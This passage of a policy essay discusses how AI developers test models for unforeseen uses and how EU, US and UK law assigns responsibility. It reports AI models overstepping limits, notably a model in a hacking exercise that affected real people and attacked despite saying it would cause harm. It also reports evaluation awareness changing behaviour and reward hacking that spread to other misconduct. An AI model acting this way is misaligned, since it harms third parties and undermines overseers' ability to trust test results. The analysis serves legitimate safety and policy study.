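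The method needs a named behaviour to measure, and it assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. That assumption does not hold when attackers change an approach that fails or when customers find a new use. A developer can use the forecasts to extend a claim from a thousand uses to a hundred thousand of the same kind.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Another approach is to ignore most uses and test for a few abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere. Developers commit to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has one threshold for automating AI research and another for helping to develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a list is short enough for experts to spend months on each ability. If a model falls well below a threshold, the developer can make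 the argument from inability, which holds for every use.

The report also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. This difference is consistent with the testing arithmetic, since almost any sample will expose a fault that is present everywhere. Anthropic also treats the sufficiency of its threat modelling as a separate claim to defend. That claim deserves close scrutiny, because a harm missing from the threat model will have no threshold or test.

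When a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can try to remove it. The Chinese company Moonshot took material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to let anyone download the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the new one was far better at hacking even after the cuts.

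The likely explanation is that breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. K3.1 Pro is good at programming and came within a point of a leading Anthropic model on one coding test. Removing the attack material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this falls well short of supporting a claim that the model cannot hack. Removal should work better for knowledge that has little to do with a model's ordinary tasks, such as the steps for making a particular pathogen. Neither thresholds nor removal addresses everyday failures such as a wrong dose.

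### Restricting the deployment

A developer can also reduce the number of uses until testing becomes manageable. Suppose a company offers the chatbot from the first example in one language, with one set of tools, for three tasks and two kinds of user, which leaves six combinations. Running 300 tests of each combination, or 1,800 in total, would bound the failure rate in each at 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 18,000 tests. The company can also hire people who know the work, as the makers of the telephone health agent did.

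A known use also makes realistic tests possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes tests for one setting, coding assistants inside an AI company. The tests varied the type of work, how freely the model could act, and whether it faced replacement. None of the models could reliably tell records of the tests from records of real use. Even for this single setting, the paper lists its coverage of possible scenarios as a limitation.

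Williams and colleagues had similar success with OpenAI's own programmers. They replayed about 120,000 coding sessions, using another model to imitate the responses of files, programs and networks. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator had a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to the network, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. OpenAI could supply these because it knew where the agent would be working.

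A limit on permitted uses is hard to enforce. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5% of a billion requests fall outside the permitted uses and that a filter stops 99% of them. Half a million would still reach a model that nobody had tested for those purposes. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, cannot enforce the limit, since anyone can run the model without the filter.

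Written instructions are weaker still. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests. A claim that depends on restricted use should rest on barriers such as blocked internet access, with evidence that they work.

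### Training for general judgement

Since nobody can list every use, the remaining approach is to try to train a model that behaves well in the unlisted ones. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that it uses in training. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, with firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The reasoning is that a model that has learned the purpose behind a rule can act on that purpose in situations the rule's author didn't foresee, where the rule itself may not fit. For example, a rule to recommend a doctor whenever someone mentions a symptom would serve most people well but would be useless to a doctor asking about a patient.

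This is the only one of the four approaches aimed directly at uses nobody foresaw. Training could plausibly carry over to such uses, because what a model learns in one area does spread to others. Bad behaviour can spread too, and models that learn to cheat on programming tasks have gone on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Experiments would have to show whether good judgement spreads far enough to support a safety claim.

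A fair experiment would exclude whole kinds of use from training and from the developer's own tests. Outsiders would then choose which of those uses to test, and the developer would predict before testing how often the model will fail. Withholding only individual questions is a weaker check, since a model can learn the style of a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that models' awareness of being tested rises sharply during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how they behave. The experiment should also compare the model with one trained on rules alone, because otherwise good results might only reflect greater ability.

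A test of judgement would have to measure actions as well as opinions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. This shows that a model can give the right answer to an ethical question and then act against it, so a high score on such questions is poor evidence that the model will use good judgement in its work. The incident isn't a clean test of the constitution, which Anthropic wrote for its general-access models.

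Test results are harder to apply to real use when a model suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one evaluation. A model can consider this without changing its behavior, and under Claude's constitution, it should behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit of the model. Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

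The same doubt applies to apparent progress. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the evaluation. When a model suspects it is being tested, good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety, while bad behaviour is stronger evidence of a problem. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

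Replayed conversations partly avoid the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the material from each conventional test, compared with 5.12% of the replays and 5.38% of real conversations. A developer could use replays to check whether a model's judgement carries over to kinds of use left out of its training, if people had already tried those uses with an earlier model.

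## Deciding who must answer for which uses

Whatever a developer tests, people will use the model in ways that nobody tested, and the law has to settle who is responsible when one of those uses causes harm. Product safety law usually starts with what the manufacturer says the product is for. A company that sells a ladder for household use tests it under household loads and prints a weight limit on it. The company doesn't have to show that the ladder is safe as scaffolding, and a builder who uses it that way takes on much of the blame if it fails.

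The European Union's AI Act applies this approach to AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It defines a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a start-up that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model is the provider of that tool.

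Rules based on a system's intended purpose are hard to apply to a general chatbot. The provider has an endless list of uses to check if the intended purpose is any task a user can type, but rules limited to particular purposes do not apply if the chatbot has none. Providers write the documents that define the purpose, so they have some choice over which of these situations applies.

The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of normal use. It defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Conversation logs make more uses foreseeable. After publishing figures showing that people come to ChatGPT for guidance, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a medical question was unexpected. But the duty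 applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose.

### Separate duties for the model

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems almost entirely by purpose. It banned a few, set strict requirements for a list of high-risk ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others subject to no more than some disclosure rules. It had no provisions for general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. The final Act of June 2024 kept the list of high-risk purposes and added duties that apply to general-purpose models regardless of how they are used.

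Among other duties, providers of general-purpose models must tell downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems, what the model can and can't do, which tasks it is intended for and what kinds of system it can go into. The downstream provider, which knows the use, then assesses the whole system. A description written for every possible product may leave out what one product's engineers need, as may the description of a motor designed for no particular car.

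The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful models because of "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models' capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through their effects on things like public health and security. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

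A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess risks, not to list uses. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others, starting from broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and drawing on incidents and experience with similar models. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could occur, test the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using levels they set beforehand, much like the capability thresholds in their own policies.

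Working backwards from harms makes the task finite but leaves out most ordinary harms. A wrong drug dose or an unfair hiring shortlist will rarely be specific to the most advanced models, so the part of the Act that regulates AI according to its purpose determines who is responsible.

The EU has since tried another way to cover unplanned uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban, even without intending such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result, getting them takes no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break it only by using a system for that purpose.

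This rule avoids the problem of intended purpose because its drafters could name the bad output. People can usually tell whether an image is of the forbidden kind, even if consent is hard to check. A ranked list of job applicants looks the same whether it is fair or not, so a rule drafted this way would be much harder to apply to hiring.

### What applies in December 2026

The amendments also delayed much of the Act, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that they left the model duties unchanged. Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement* gives the starting dates for those duties and the fines attached to them.

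| Rules | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | In force, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force for a few days |
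| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |

Developers of general-purpose models already face fines, while the rules for the uses most likely to hurt an individual are a year or more away.

### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer receives 400 applications for 20 jobs. A manager uploads them to a general chatbot that the company subscribes to and asks for a ranking. Assume first that this happens in 2028, when the hiring rules apply.

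The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates. A listed system can be exempt from the strict duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job is almost certainly profiling, so whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on whether anybody intended it for hiring, which in turn depends on what its maker has written about it.

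| What the maker says about hiring | Who is the provider of a high-risk system? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises the chatbot for screening applicants | The maker | The maker owes the provider's duties and the retailer owes the deployer's |
| Offers it for any office task and doesn't mention hiring | Unclear | Each can argue that the other is responsible |
| Clearly rules out high-risk uses | The retailer, if it has changed the purpose | The retailer owes the provider's duties, possibly without the maker's help |

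If the maker is the provider, the retailer's duties are manageable. The retailer must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, keep the logs and tell applicants that it is using AI. The maker has the heavier work of managing risks, documenting the system, showing that it is accurate enough and assessing whether it complies with the law.

Article 25, *Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, can move all of that to the retailer. A deployer becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", in a way that makes it high-risk. The original maker then stops being the provider of that specific system but keeps its duties for the underlying model.

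It isn't clear that uploading some CVs changes the chatbot's intended purpose. That purpose is by definition what the provider intends, and a customer who ignores the instructions doesn't alter it. On this reading the manager has only misused the chatbot, so there may be no high-risk system and nobody who owes the hiring duties. That would be an odd result for a use that the Act lists by name. The wording of Article 25 supports the opposite reading, because it expressly covers deployers and general-purpose systems. So does Recital 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, under which a general-purpose system may itself serve as a high-risk one. The case for that reading would be stronger if the retailer had built a reusable screening tool with its own standing instructions. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, and these could settle the point.

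A retailer that becomes the provider will struggle to document a model it didn't train. The July amendments therefore require the original maker to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the terms of use could leave the retailer without the information it needs to meet its duties as provider.

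Ruling out high-risk uses may not free a maker from having to help. A separate paragraph of the same article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or system for it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. That paragraph has no exemption for makers who rule out high-risk uses. A retailer could argue that the maker still has to help, and the maker could reply that it never agreed to supply a hiring system.

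Even the choice of regulator is uncertain. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most companies that deploy AI systems. A retailer that becomes the legal provider of a chatbot somebody else developed could plausibly come under either regulator.

In December 2026 the retailer has none of these hiring duties. It is subject to data protection and discrimination law, and to a mild requirement in the AI Act to help its staff understand AI. The hiring rules may not apply to it immediately in 2027 either. They apply to a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly, and it is debatable whether a new use for an unchanged chatbot would count.

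### Working around the rules

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report states that companies can redirect AI systems around rules, citing a 2017 study by Matthias Thiemann and Jan Lepoutre on rule evasion in financial markets. Banks can restructure a product until it falls outside a regulated category, and it is reasonable to expect something similar from AI companies whose product can move to another use without restructuring. However, the study contains no evidence about AI, and there appears to be no documented case of an AI company moving a general-purpose model between applications to avoid rules.

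The closest evidence comes from hiring. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only where the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may have used no such tool, or decided that theirs wasn't covered because a manager made the final decision. The researchers couldn't tell which employers were lawfully exempt and which were evading the law, and an enforcement agency looking from outside would have the same difficulty.

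AI hardware offers a clearer example of designing around a rule. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips, which were legal until the government tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia was willing to redesign its products around a threshold, but a chip's speed is easier to verify than a chatbot's purpose. The January 2025 claim is therefore a plausible prediction, and the exemption in Article 25 gives it an early test. If chatbot makers rule out high-risk uses in their terms while their own logs show customers ranking applicants every day, the prediction will look much stronger.

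### Rules based on catastrophe and rules based on claims

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies largely regardless of what a model is for. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, through causes such as a model assisting with weapons or escaping control.

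This spares the developer from listing uses, but it leaves nearly all of them out. The retailer's ranking is plainly outside the law. A thousand patients who each receive a wrong dose in a different hospital are probably outside it too, because they don't add up to a single incident. The law does require developers to state their models' intended uses when they release them, but it doesn't require evidence that each use is safe.

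American medical device law, by contrast, depends heavily on what a company claims its product is for. Software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, and regulators infer that intention from advertising, design and sales practices. A company that advertises a model for detecting skin cancer must expect to meet the Food and Drug Administration's requirements, but it may not have to if it sells the same model as a general assistant, even if thousands of people use it to check their moles. Under the agency's rules, a company's knowledge that health professionals use its product for something else doesn't by itself make that an intended use.

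If makers answer for the uses they claim, those uses can be tested properly, with the right patients and a known standard of success. But this gives makers a reason to avoid claiming a use, and an assistant can still give a great deal of medical advice without being advertised for it.

### Developers or deployers

The UK government has cited AI's many applications as a reason to regulate deployers. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. A retailer that uses a chatbot to screen job applicants knows what the job involves, which applicants it has turned away before and whether a manager reads the CVs or just accepts the chatbot's list. It can also decide not to use AI. The chatbot's maker knows none of this in advance, and if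 it had to answer for every use, it might make the chatbot refuse whole categories of harmless requests.

A business that knows the context in which it uses an AI may still be unable to find the AI's faults. Suppose the chatbot selects 10% of applicants from one group and 8% of equally good applicants from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, the retailer would need about 3,200 applicants in each group, and it has 400 altogether. It could more easily change only the names on a set of CVs and have the chatbot rank them again, but the chatbot's maker could run that test once for all its customers.

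*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, similarly finds that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee's recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

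Developers have the test results, and only they can retrain the model. A fault in the model can affect every customer, and so can a repair. Many uses also have no deployer. Under the EU AI Act, a person using AI for private purposes isn't a deployer, so when a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever, only the company behind the chatbot has duties. Most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with work, so a law that relied on deployers would do little to regulate them.

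These advantages have limits. A developer may see little of what happens inside other companies' products, and one that publishes its model's weights can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. British courts can also reach the furniture retailer on the high street more easily than most leading developers, which are in the United States and China.

It seems best to divide duties between the developer and the deployer according to what each can find out. The developer would answer for faults that remain whatever the model is used for, and the deployer for whether the model suits the job. A developer that can see from its logs that a use is common should also have to tell deployers about the failures it knows of, even if its terms forbid that use. This would be a small burden, and companies that ignore the terms are the most likely to need the warning. The EU's exemption for makers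 who rule out high-risk uses takes the opposite approach.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) would shift more responsibility to developers. Its starting point is that frontier AI can serve many purposes and that Britain has no legislative framework for its safety. It identifies ten gaps, including no independent checks on safety claims, no safety evidence before release, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. It suggests that five approaches may be necessary together: rules aimed at known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

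The government hasn't adopted that programme. When the committee's chair questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, he called it the start of "a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A general duty to prevent harm is attractive because it would cover uses that nobody planned. But almost any widely used model will contribute to some harm, so a court would need to know how much harm a developer must prevent and how much useful work it must give up to do so. The committee lists the lack of a definition of acceptable harm as the first gap.
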